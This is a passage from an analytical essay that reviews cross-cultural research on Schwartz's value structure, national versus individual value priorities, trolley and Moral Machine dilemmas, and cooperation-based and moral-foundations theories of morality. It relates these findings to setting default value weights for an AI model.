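Researchers had noticed the flattening ten years earlier. Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues (2008), in *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures*, analyzed answers to Schwartz's original survey from students and teachers in 38 countries. The theory described the average structure very well, but individual samples departed from it by more than chance could explain, and the contrast between growth and protection was greater in more developed countries. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011), in *The structural organization of human values*, found the same tendency in 71 representative samples from 32 countries in the European survey. Both teams treated this tendency as a qualification to a theory that their data otherwise supported.

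Bilsky and colleagues wrote that the model fits "somewhat less well" in less developed societies, although their own correlation between a country's development and its growth–protection conflict was about −0.85. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, thought this wording understated the problem and wanted a measure of absolute size. Using 98 European samples from 33 countries, they divided the variation in people's answers among three sources: the tendency to rate everything alike, the social–personal contrast and the growth–protection contrast.

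The growth–protection contrast accounted for 22% of the variation in Austria in 2002 and 2% in Turkey in 2008. Each of the 21 portraits contributes 4.8% of the total, so a contrast below that level carries less information than a single portrait. The share was under 5% in nine samples, from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. Across countries, it correlated at 0.76 with an index of development that included income, broadband access and women's seats in parliament. Strack and Dobewall concluded that the conflict between social and personal values is universal but the distinction between growth and protection is not.

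Turkey also complicates their conclusion. Its social–personal contrast was the weakest of all the samples in 2008, at 10%, and its respondents had the strongest tendency to rate everything alike, at 32%. Samples where this tendency was stronger generally had a weaker growth–protection contrast (correlation −0.71), so some of the flattening may reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, searched more widely and found a less orderly pattern. They collected 318 tables of correlations from 88 studies, including the European survey, and sorted them into eight clusters of similar tables. Three clusters matched the circle well. In two others the values split into a social clump and a personal clump, as on the flattened circle. One of these two consisted mostly of Eastern European samples from the European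 survey. The other mixed samples from many regions and included seven of the eight tables from sub-Saharan Africa.

However, Eastern European samples from outside the European survey were part of another cluster, which roughly followed the circle. The structure found in Eastern Europe thus varied with the survey and its respondents. Steinmetz and colleagues don't attribute the failures to culture alone. National income can't fully explain them either, because it doesn't depend on which questionnaire researchers use.

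### A difference in people or in questionnaires?

Rudnev and colleagues argue that the values themselves are related differently across countries. A flaw in one questionnaire might produce the same pattern, but they consider it highly implausible that the same flaw would recur in three questionnaires and several kinds of samples. This argument is good, but slightly weakened because the World Values Survey adapted its portraits from the European ones, so those two questionnaires could share a flaw. Their uncentered analysis is stronger support, because the effects of income on neighboring values remained, so centering did not create them.

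Careless answering is also an unlikely cause. It adds random noise, which pulls centered correlations toward −0.33. In poorer countries, the correlations between neighboring values move away from that figure, as the growth pair becomes more negative and the social pair more positive.

Even a real difference in correlations doesn't mean that people experience their values differently. The growth–protection contrast was weakest where the average person was closest to the self-protection end (Strack and Dobewall report a correlation of 0.81). If nearly everyone in a country puts safety first, their answers vary too little to reveal a conflict between safety and exploration, even if each of them feels one. The debate over measurement invariance includes a similar argument about the ends of a rating scale.

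An earlier analysis by Magun, Rudnev and Peter Schmidt, which Rudnev and colleagues summarize, suggests another way for a correlation between values to change. It sorted Europeans into five groups by their priorities. Four groups, about 80% of the people, were spread along the social–personal line. The remaining 20% gave high priority to both openness and self-transcendence. This group was much more common in rich countries and absent from some poorer ones. Adding such people to a population raises the correlation between openness and self-transcendence even if nobody else's priorities change.

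The structure claim is about what people experience as compatible, so studies of individuals address it more directly. Rudnev and colleagues cite two such studies. Gollan and Witte found that the circle fit the individual value profiles of more than 70% of European respondents, with a poorer fit in Southern and Eastern Europe. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz found it in almost every individual in British, American and Iranian samples. The second result suggests that the circle could hold for individuals even where it looks flat across a population, but three countries are too few to establish this.

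Newer data also contain exceptions to the income pattern. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's test of 49 cultural groups, South Korea was among the groups that fell short of a good match in the direction that separates growth from protection, while India and Vietnam matched well. The Korean sample had only 271 people, with an average age of 21, so it may not represent the country well.

### Order and strength

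Schwartz can accept nearly all of these correlations without giving up his theory. Schwartz and Cieciuch write that "the theory refers only to their order", so the distances between values on the circle can vary. Schwartz had told Steinmetz and colleagues the same thing. On this view, a value should correlate more highly with its neighbors than with its opposite, but none of those correlations has to be positive. Rudnev calls it a common misconception that compatible values must correlate positively.

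The reply is fair, since Schwartz never predicted equal distances, but the claim that remains is modest. The reply also explains how two sets of results that seem to conflict can both be right. Schwartz and Cieciuch compared maps with Tucker's phi, which stays the same if every coordinate in one direction shrinks by the same proportion. A circle squashed to half its height would still get a perfect score of 1. Some of the 40 groups that passed in the growth–protection direction could therefore have only a weak contrast between growth and protection values.

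Even the order of the correlations may not hold in every country. Self-enhancement should conflict more with self-transcendence, its opposite, than with conservation, its neighbor. The overall averages fit this pattern (−0.56 against −0.41), but in the later wave of the World Values Survey, which covered 52 countries and territories, the two correlations were nearly equal (−0.45 and −0.46). With averages this close, some countries almost certainly have the order reversed, so Rudnev's statement that the relative order of the correlations does not vary between countries is too strong for this survey. However, that wave used only ten portraits, and Rudnev and colleagues treat its results with caution.

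### Guessing one weight from another

A designer who wants to fill in missing weights needs the strength of the correlations between values as well as their order. Suppose an assistant has only one fact about a user, a self-transcendence score one standard deviation above the national average, and must estimate the user's conservation score. The best simple estimate, in standard deviations from the average, equals the correlation between the two values. That is 0.55 above average in the sample with the highest correlation and 0.45 below in the sample with the lowest. The worldwide average correlation of 0.08 would barely move the estimate from the national average, and it would explain less than 1% of the variation in conservation among users.

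This could reverse the advice in the family-firm example, where the choice depended on whether conservation or openness mattered more. A 24-year-old who mentions only a strong concern for other people might hear "stay" in one country and "go" in another. Both answers would follow from sound local statistics, but either could be wrong for this person, because even a correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained.

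Guessing across the main opposition, from openness to conservation, is safer. If a user is one standard deviation above average on openness, the guess for conservation is always below average, by between 0.45 and 0.86 standard deviations. This is partly because the weights add up to a fixed total, so a system with no knowledge of the circle could lower each of the other three values by 0.33. The worldwide correlations improve on this for conservation (−0.73) and self-enhancement (+0.09), but barely for self-transcendence (−0.41).

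One remedy is to store a separate table of correlations for each country. The relations would then be local too, leaving little more than the list of values and the two main oppositions at the shared level. Designers could not reliably estimate a missing country's table from income, which leaves too much of the variation unexplained. A simpler remedy is to ask users about each opposition, novelty against custom and their own success against other people's welfare, without inferring one answer from the other.

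A developer setting national defaults cannot assume that correlations between people also hold between countries' averages. Korotayev, Zinkina and colleagues (2019), in *Human Values and Modernization*, compared national averages from the World Values Survey and a related European survey. Openness and self-enhancement were negatively correlated across Europe, the Americas, Australia and New Zealand (−0.35) but positively correlated across Asia and Africa (+0.65). Korotayev and colleagues doubt that stage of development explains most of this contrast, because self-enhancement still rises with income in Asia and North Africa at income levels where it already falls in Europe. A rule for estimating a country's average on one value from its average on another would therefore need a regional adjustment, even among equally rich countries.

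Any such table would also need updating. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries*, an analysis of 261 European samples from 2002 to 2024, found that the theoretical model fit the data overall but that the basic structure had changed over time. The questionnaire worked consistently enough to compare relations among values from one round to another in only 17 of the 35 countries with repeated surveys.

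## How much priorities differ between countries and between people

Priorities differ between countries, but average rankings are similar in most of them, and people within a country differ from each other far more than countries do.

### A ranking that most countries share

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) looked for agreement in data that researchers had mostly used to find differences. They took ratings from Schwartz's original survey in 63 countries and ranked the ten basic values by average importance. Thirteen samples were at least roughly representative of a general population, though some covered a single city or only employed people. The others were schoolteachers from 56 countries and college students from 54.

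| Value | Rank in general samples | Rank among teachers | Rank among students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 2 (tie) | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | 2 (tie) | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Schwartz and Bardi then correlated the ten averages in each sample with the averages of the other samples of its kind. The correlations averaged about 0.9, and the correlation was at least 0.80 for 83% of samples. Their tentative explanation is that a group can't survive unless its members cooperate, so families everywhere teach children early to be helpful and honest. Groups also need people to work hard and solve new problems, and can allow self-interest only as long as it doesn't undermine the group.

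A correlation this high still leaves room for important disagreements. If a country followed the common order but swapped security with hedonism, its ranking would still correlate at 0.89 with the common one, but an assistant advising someone in that country whether to spend their savings on a long trip should probably answer differently. In real data, the averages for teachers and students correlate at 0.93, but the two groups differ significantly on eight of the ten values, with teachers caring more about security, tradition and conformity.

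Benevolence and universalism are near the top of the ranking, achievement is in the middle and power is last, so people in most places put other people's welfare above their own success. Openness and conservation have no such clear order. Openness combines self-direction, which is near the top, with stimulation, which is near the bottom. Conservation combines two middling values with tradition, which is also low. In the general samples, the average rank is 5.25 for the openness values and 6 for the conservation values. A developer could therefore start every user with more weight on concern for others than on success, but would have no worldwide default for the conflict between openness and conservation, which decides the family-firm case. Local weights would probably have to settle that conflict.

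The clearest exceptions were the Black African samples, which all put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Students in Fiji and the Philippines showed the same pattern. The African students' averages correlated at only 0.73 with the worldwide averages, but at 0.94 with those of other African countries. Some of these samples had unreliable answers, but carelessness is unlikely to produce the same order in country after country. Employed white South Africans matched the common ranking more closely than any other general sample (0.97), so a profile for a region can miss whole communities within it. In the other regions with enough data, countries resembled their neighbors only slightly more than they resembled the rest of the world.

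Some of the worldwide agreement may come from the questionnaire, since people in every country rated the same list. Schwartz and Bardi repeatedly split the items for each value at random into two halves and compared the averages. These correlated at 0.82, even after a correction for the shorter lists, so choosing different items can change the averages about as much as choosing a different country. But a very different questionnaire gave almost the same averages among 200 Israeli students (a correlation of 0.95).

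### How little a country reveals about a person

Average rankings don't show how widely people vary around the average. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, measured this in three collections of surveys with about 169,000 respondents: students and teachers from 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and representative samples from 62 countries in the World Values Survey. The usual statistic for this purpose is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of all variation that lies between groups:

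intraclass correlation = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

Suppose four people in one country rate tradition 2, 4, 4 and 6, and four people in another rate it 3, 5, 5 and 7. The national averages are 4 and 5. Each is half a point from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.25. The variance within each country is 2, which makes the intraclass correlation 0.25 / 2.25, or 11%. (With real samples, researchers also correct for averages that differ by chance.) There are 16 ways to pair a person from the first country with a person from the second, and in five of them the person from the less traditional country rates tradition higher.

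Real countries differ by about this much or less. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites Fischer and Schwartz's finding that country explains only 2–12% of the variation among people on average. At 12%, a system that guesses an unknown user's score from the national average instead of the worldwide one reduces its typical error by about 6%. At 2%, the reduction is 1%. Asking the user a single question would reduce the error by 20% if the answer correlated at 0.6 with the user's full score.

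Differences between countries account for little of the variation in people's priorities, even among people with the same job. *Burnout among psychotherapists*, a survey in 12 European countries, found a pattern similar to Fischer and Schwartz's, so differences in occupation can't be the main reason people in the same country have different priorities.

Fischer and Schwartz found that people everywhere largely agreed that values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence were highly important. Only conformity seemed to them a good candidate for measuring culture as a system of shared meanings, which fits the African rankings. This exception is awkward for developers because conformity is also one of the values that respondents in many countries barely distinguish from neighboring values.

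The true country share is probably somewhat higher than these figures. People answer the same question differently from day to day, and this noise counts as variation within countries. If noise made up 40% of all variation, a country share of 12% would be 20% of what remained. Where scalar invariance fails, however, some of the difference between national averages may come from people in different countries reading the questions differently.

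How large such differences sound depends a good deal on how researchers report them. *Human values and value instantiations* (Hanel, 2016) gives an example about moral attitudes in which a researcher could correctly report either highly significant differences between Britons and Eastern Europeans or 84% similarity. Hanel also compared groups by nationality, age, religion and three other categories, and found that pairs of groups were on average more than 90% similar on measures such as values and trust.

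### Average profiles that fit few people

A national average can also hide a division. Suppose half the people in the family firm's town have the open profile and half have the conserving one. Each resident clearly prefers one of the two drafts, but the drafts tie under the town's average profile because it gives openness and conservation equal weight.

To avoid this problem, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, counted how many people fit each of several types instead of averaging people's scores, which they call the *distribution approach*. They used the value circle to derive ten ideal rankings, each with a different basic value at the top. In the ranking for stimulation, for example, hedonism and self-direction share second place, while conformity, tradition and security share last. They correlated each person's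 ten value scores with all ten rankings and assigned the person to the ranking with the highest correlation, if it was at least 0.50.

Witte and colleagues applied the method to about 92,000 people from 30 countries in two rounds of the European Social Survey. These are some results from the later round:

| Country | Most common type | Second most common type | People who fit no type |
|---|---|---|---|
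| Sweden | Universalism, 31% | Benevolence, 21% | 19% |
| Germany | Universalism, 28% | Benevolence, 20% | 29% |
| Poland | Benevolence, 27% | Conformity, 20% | 26% |
| Lithuania | Tradition, 12% | Conformity, 11% | 41% |
| Hungary | Benevolence, 10% | Tradition, 7% | 53% |

Even the largest type in any country, universalism in Finland, included only 32% of people, so a national default designed for the most common type would be designed for a minority everywhere. It would often suit people of neighboring types too, because their priorities are similar. In Sweden, 70% of people belong to one of three neighboring types (self-direction, universalism and benevolence), while in Lithuania no three neighboring types include more than about a third of people. A national default could work tolerably in Sweden and badly in Lithuania, and a developer could not tell this from the two countries' averages.

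Overall, about 30% of people fit none of the ten types. Some may have answered carelessly, and the questionnaire measures individuals only roughly because it has just two portraits for most values. But the threshold for fitting a type is not strict, since by a rough calculation someone with ten random scores would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching it. A system that used the circle to fill in missing weights would often guess wrong for people who fit no type, who are the majority in Hungary.

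### Values of people and values of countries

Values that conflict in individuals can rise and fall together across countries. Suppose researchers center everyone's ratings and get these scores for three people in each of two countries (the numbers are invented).

| | Achievement | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1, three people | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Country 2, three people | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |

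In two hypothetical countries, people who care more about achievement care less about benevolence, but the second country has higher averages on both and lower averages on some other values. A researcher who saw only the national averages would conclude that achievement and benevolence are compatible. This pattern is possible because the things that make two Swedes differ, such as age and temperament, need not be the things that make Sweden differ from another country, such as wealth and law.

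Schwartz therefore has a second theory for countries, which groups the same values into seven cultural orientations (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018, *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*). Intellectual and emotional autonomy contrast with embeddedness in a group, egalitarianism contrasts with hierarchy, and harmony with the world contrasts with mastery of it. Schwartz measures these orientations by averaging the answers of people in each country.

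Witte and colleagues object to the averaging here too, arguing that researchers should average people only if their profiles are similar, just as psychologists combine several questions into one score only if the answers correlate. They instead compare how common each type is in each country and find two contrasts between countries, which they call Alteration versus Preservation and Amenability versus Dominance. These explain 95% of the variation in the types' frequency rankings across countries. But the evidence for exactly two contrasts is weak, because each country's ranking covered only 11 categories and a statistical check slightly favored a single contrast.

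An assistant answers one person at a time, so a two-level design has to use the value structure found among individuals, even if its default weights come from a country. It cannot use Schwartz's seven orientations or the two contrasts to predict which other values a particular user is likely to hold. *Cultures and Persons* makes the general point that national scores are based on individuals but do not represent them. A developer who wants a national default would do better to start with counts of how many people belong to each type than with an average, because the counts also show how many people the default is likely to suit.

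### The same value in different acts

Two people can share the same value structure and priorities and still disagree about which acts serve a value. Psychologists call the concrete acts that people associate with a value its *instantiations*. Hanel, Maio and colleagues give the example of Turkey, where people value equality as much as people in other European countries do but support gender equality less. Turks who care more about equality in the abstract are slightly less likely to support equality between men and women.

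In their first study, Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked 630 people at universities in northeastern Brazil, southwestern India and south Wales to describe situations in which a value mattered. The study covered 23 values, and each person answered about four. When asked about protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians mentioned throwing garbage in a bin, compared with 3% of the Indians. When asked about creativity, 57% of the British mentioned art, compared with 6% of the Indians. Differences this large were rare, mainly because people within each country gave such varied examples. At least half of the people who answered about a value mentioned the same example in only seven cases in Brazil, seven in the United Kingdom and none in India. The comparison between Brazil and the United Kingdom is more reliable than those with India, because the Indian students wrote in English and the researchers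 struggled to interpret some of their answers.

The second study tested whether people recognize examples they might not have thought of themselves. Hanel, Maio and colleagues gave 677 Brazilian and British students a list of acts and asked which of six values each act promoted most. The Brazilians matched 94 of 138 acts to the intended value, and the British matched 110 of 137. Abstract values thus mean similar things in both countries, with some large exceptions. For example, 83% of the British students said that "Living your own life and not following the crowd" promoted freedom, while 84% of the Brazilians said it promoted self-discipline. Schwartz puts freedom under self-direction and self-discipline under conformity, on opposite sides of the circle.

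In the family-firm example, a disagreement like this would change the scores but not the weights. Draft A, which encourages studying abroad, gets only 1 point for conservation. If the user saw making one's own way as a form of self-discipline, the draft might deserve a 4. Its total under the conserving profile would then rise from 2.3 to 3.5, equal to draft B's. A system with local weights would therefore also need local judgments about which acts serve which values. Setting these judgments by country would help only a little, because people in the same country disagreed so much about typical examples.

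### Drift since 1981 and the case for a national level

National priorities also change. *Worldwide divergence of values* compares the answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to 40 World Values Survey questions from 1981 to 2022. National averages moved apart on 27 of the questions. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. The share of people who chose obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan between each country's first and most recent surveys.

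Many of these questions are about particular conduct, such as divorce, so they are weaker evidence about broad goals like Schwartz's. The average trend was also small, and most of the clear increase came in the first five of the survey's seven waves. Still, a developer who had used the early surveys to set defaults for Australia and Pakistan would have treated them as much more alike than they are now. Rich Western countries moved away from the rest of the world in their values, while countries in the same region became more similar. Internal disagreement rose in some countries and fell in others.

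An AI that used personal weights instead of national ones would still need to update them. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* analyzed 11 years of data from 10,860 people. Lasting differences between people accounted for 45% of the variation in hedonism and 59% in conformity (intraclass correlations, with each person as a group). The rest was variation in each person's answers over time. Some of it was noise, but a profile that someone fills in at 24 may well be out of date at 35.

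Part of the best case for keeping a national level is that countries are growing further apart. If they continue to diverge on questions such as obedience and divorce, a single worldwide default will suit fewer of them. A national default also requires no effort from the user and slightly improves the first guess when the system has no other information about them. The improvement could be large in some places. A worldwide default would put self-direction near the top in Ghana and Uganda, where the average student or teacher put conformity first, although a regional default might work there about as well as a national one.

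*Cultures and Persons* also argues that national differences can help researchers predict how individuals vary. A country's customs can matter to a decision even when the user doesn't share them. The 24-year-old may care little about tradition but still needs to know how relatives and neighbors are likely to react to someone leaving the family firm. An assistant can include that information without giving tradition any more weight. The evidence supports using national priorities as starting weights only if developers update them with new surveys and the assistant follows the user's own priorities once the user has expressed them.

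## Moral dilemmas and moral rules across cultures

Schwartz's questionnaires measure what people care about, but not which acts they consider right or wrong, and users will ask an assistant about both. Researchers who study moral judgment have reported a pattern that people nearly everywhere share but that varies locally in strength, much like the one behind the two-level design. Their evidence comes from imaginary dilemmas, ethnographers' accounts and other questionnaires, so it could support the design independently of the value circle. Whether it does depends on what people share, which differs from study to study.

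### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

The trolley problem is a thought experiment in which someone can save five people from a runaway railway car at the cost of one person's life. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put three versions of it to 70,000 people online. In Switch, a man can divert the car onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, who survive only because the one person's body stops the car. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person off a bridge into the car's path.

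The death in Switch is a side effect of saving the five, while the death in Footbridge is the means of saving them and also takes physical force. Loop falls in between because the man uses no force on anyone but needs the victim's body to stop the car. Averaged across countries, 81% of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. Awad and colleagues found this order in all 42 countries they studied, each of which had at least 200 participants. In an earlier project with 19 countries, the order of Switch and Loop was reversed in two, but those two had so few participants that chance could explain it.

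The distances between the cases are less uniform. In countries with large samples, the gap between Switch and Loop was similar, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied a good deal, and chance has little influence in samples that size. So countries seem to differ in how much the push matters to people, as well as in how readily people accept sacrifice at all. Acceptance of the push averaged 51% and varied widely, so a majority of respondents accepted it in some countries but not in others. An assistant that had learned only the shared order could predict that people object more to pushing someone than to flipping a switch, but not whether most people in a given country approve of the push.

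Awad and colleagues connect acceptance of sacrifice with *relational mobility*, how easily people in a society can form new relationships. In earlier experiments, people had less trust in someone who endorsed sacrifice in a trolley problem. Losing a friend's trust does more harm where friendships last for life and are hard to replace, so people there may avoid expressing such a view, or may come to find it unthinkable. Across the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with acceptance at 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The link remained after Awad and colleagues controlled for individualism, religiosity and national income.

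The explanation is still speculative. Asian countries account for most of the correlation, and the significance levels imply that there were only six of them. The experiments on trust took place in Western societies with high mobility, so they don't show that endorsing sacrifice loses people friends in low-mobility societies, as the explanation requires. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite prediction is also plausible, since people who can easily change friends have to compete for them and might guard their reputations more carefully. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* tested a related idea, that people in more mobile societies are more generous and cooperative, and found no such pattern. That result counts slightly against the idea that competition for friends makes people guard their reputations, but it is also a reason not to expect relational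 mobility to explain moral differences in general.

About 20,000 of the participants described themselves in a survey. Three quarters were men, three quarters were younger than 32, and 73% had been to college. Their similar backgrounds may exaggerate the agreement, as with the students and teachers in Schwartz's surveys. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice among small-scale farmers in Nicaragua, so educated internet users are not the only people willing to sacrifice one person for five. But the claim of universality is about the order of the three cases, and the evidence for that order still comes mostly from people who chose to visit a website.

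### Forty million decisions about self-driving cars

The trolley questions were an extra feature of that website, which the same researchers had built to study self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each scene shows a car whose brakes have failed, and the visitor chooses whether it stays on course or swerves. The scenes differ in nine features, such as how many people would die, how old they are and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

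For each feature, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often visitors spared characters who had it than characters who didn't, averaging over everything else in the scenes. The difference for youth was 49 percentage points, so visitors choosing between young and old characters spared the young about three times in four.

They then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three groups. The Western group contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists of Latin America together with France and some places with French influence. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, a paper on using public attitudes in ethics, describes the nine preferences as shared by people all over the world and ranks them by strength:

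| Rank | Preference | Differences between the three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans over pets | Weaker in the Southern group |
| 2 | More lives over fewer | Strongest in the Western group |
| 3 | Young over old | Weaker in the Eastern group, stronger in the Southern |
| 4 | People crossing legally over jaywalkers | About the same |
| 5 | Higher social status over lower | Weaker in the Eastern group, stronger in the Southern |
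| 6 | Fit over unfit | Stronger in the Southern group |
| 7 | Women over men | Stronger in the Southern group |
| 8 | Pedestrians over passengers | About the same |
| 9 | Staying on course over swerving | Some variation |

The same groups appeared among visitors who looked only at the pictures, so differences in translation can't explain them. But the statistical method sorts countries into groups whether or not natural divisions exist, and it gives weak preferences as much influence as strong ones. The differences in the strength of preferences are therefore more informative than the number of groups.

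Some of these differences correlate with a country's culture and economy. People in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger number, and people in collectivistic cultures had a weaker preference for saving the young. Visitors from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers. In countries with more economic inequality, visitors more strongly favored high-status characters over low-status ones. This last result is worrying for anyone who wants to use such data as local weights, because a car tuned to the preferences of an unequal country would further disadvantage its poor.

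The sample has the same weakness as the trolley sample, because visitors chose to take part. Awad and colleagues examined the nearly 500,000 who gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and found that none of these reversed the direction of any preference. They also note that countries culturally closer to the United States had preferences more like its own (a correlation of 0.49), which would be unlikely if the answers were meaningless. Both findings support the direction of the preferences and the existence of national differences. They are weaker evidence for the exact strength of a preference in any one country, because internet users who play a web game that began in English are probably less typical of the population in Pakistan than in Canada.

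Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object to the Moral Machine's format, which made visitors choose whom to spare and didn't let them ask the car to ignore who the people were. When Bigman and Gray changed the format, people overwhelmingly wanted cars to treat human lives equally. The two results are compatible, because people can lean one way when forced to choose without wanting cars to follow that preference as a rule. Suppose, in an invented example, that 60 people in 100 want no distinction by age, 35 want cars to spare the young and 5 want them to spare the old. If 40 of the 60 pick the young when they have to pick someone, 75 in 100 will spare the young, which is about what the Moral Machine recorded.

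### A popular preference and a German rule

In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving published rules for accidents of this kind. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as nearly everyone on the Moral Machine did. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but it prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age. This prohibition conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the data. The four characters that visitors spared most were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman.

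Awad and colleagues think policymakers need not follow public opinion, but if they give children no special status, they will have to explain why and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. This argument is about what the public will accept, and Awad and colleagues leave open whether the commission's rule is right.

Age is a hard case because there is a serious argument for favoring the young. A child has more life to lose, and since everyone is young once, a rule that favors the young could treat people equally over their lifetimes. But an old man has as much right to protection as anyone else, even if most people would rather save a child. The same experiment also found a preference for saving executives over homeless people, and it is hard to think of a good argument for that one. Both preferences appear in the data in the same form, as differences in percentage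 points, so a developer who copied every widely shared preference would copy both.

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* is one of several attempts to give public attitudes a more limited role. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes others, which combine laypeople's intuitions with expert judgment when setting ethical rules for vehicles. In a two-level design, the German prohibition would have to be part of the normative floor. Weights can't guarantee it, because a country that gave age a weight of zero could later change that weight.

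### Seven kinds of cooperation

Accidents with two possible victims are rare, and most moral rules concern ordinary conduct. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for such rules in ethnography, the detailed accounts that researchers write after living in a society. Their theory is that morality consists of solutions to the problems people face when they cooperate. They took seven such solutions from biology and game theory (the mathematics of situations where each person's outcome depends on what others do) and predicted that every society would approve of them.

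| Kind of cooperation | Example | Societies with evidence of approval, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | Not stealing | 54 |
| Helping family | Caring for a frail relative | 47 |
| Helping one's group | Taking its side in a dispute | 44 |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favor, or taking revenge | 43 |
| Respect for superiors | Obeying elders | 35 |
| Bravery | Courage in battle | 32 |
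| Fair division | Settling a dispute over land by compromise | 9 |

Curry and colleagues collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources on 60 societies around the world, ranging from hunter-gatherers to modern states. Coders read each paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviors as good or bad. They made 962 such observations, and 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a Pacific island society, where an ethnographer wrote that people admired open theft as a sign of fearlessness. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk supported respect for property.

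This is good evidence against the idea that some societies reverse these rules, but weaker evidence that every society has all seven. The typical society had evidence for four or five, and fair division appeared in only nine of the 60. Curry and colleagues attribute many of the gaps to missing information, which is plausible because societies with more text in the archive also showed more of the rules (a correlation of 0.43). The coding also made positive results easier to find, since the phrase "family loyalty" alone counted as approval. In a 2019 World Economic Forum article, Curry goes further and says that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code," although the study has no evidence either way on fair division from the other 51 societies.

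*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies, using software to find words connected with each kind of cooperation. Most of the seven appeared in most societies and in every region, with small differences by region and by how people made their living. The larger sample removes some doubt about the choice of societies. However, the study is only partly independent of the earlier one, because Curry worked on both and both used ethnographic archives, which may reflect what ethnographers tended to notice and ignore.

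Neither study measured how much people in a society care about each rule or what they do when two rules conflict. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others, and that the duty of revenge sometimes gave way to group harmony. In a published comment, the philosopher David Wong gives an example within one tradition. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while his later follower Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both could agree that helping one's family and respecting property are good. The disagreement in the family-firm case could also continue even if everyone agreed that children should help their parents.

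Other commentators doubt that cooperation covers all of morality. The psychologist Paul Bloom cites rules about sex and the treatment of the dead, and Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite the prohibition on killing cows in India. Curry and colleagues reply that some of these rules may serve cooperation, but accept that this is still untested. Until someone tests this, a developer who used the seven rules as a complete list would risk leaving out concerns that matter greatly to many users.

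People can all accept a rule and still disagree about what it requires. Curry and colleagues counted both equal shares and shares according to effort as fair division. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other before they divided the earnings. The player who did more work thought shares in proportion to work were fairer, while the other thought equal shares were fairer. An assistant asked to divide the money would have to side with one of them.

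### The same foundations with different links

*Moral foundations theory* explains moral judgment by a few basic concerns, originally care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) divided fairness into equality and *proportionality*, the idea that rewards should match contributions. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes the people psychologists study most.) The researchers wrote 36 statements, six for each foundation, and asked 3,902 people in 19 countries how well each statement described them.

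The statements grouped into the same six foundations across the countries, so people from Kenya to Japan seem to recognize the same concerns. Average scores varied most for purity, where they were much higher in countries culturally distant from the United States. Purity is also the only foundation whose national averages Atari and colleagues advise comparing with caution, because too many of its questions worked differently in different places.

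The findings so far resemble the value circle, but the relations among the foundations also varied between countries. People who cared more about equality also tended to care more about proportionality in the United Arab Emirates (a correlation of 0.47), while the two were unrelated in Belgium (−0.04). In an American sample, as in Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations formed another. Peru had a different division, with equality and purity together, and the remaining 16 countries had none. Authority had the strongest links to the other foundations in 14 countries, but loyalty did in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Argentina, equality did in Belgium, and proportionality did in Morocco.

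Some of this variation may come from people who rate everything highly, as with the Turkish students, because Atari and colleagues appear not to have centered the scores. This could explain some of the gap between the Emirates and Belgium, but it doesn't easily explain why equality clusters with purity in Peru. The Peruvian cluster could be accidental, though, because each country had only about 200 participants. The participants were also "educated enough to complete the surveys online", according to the researchers, as quoted in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024).

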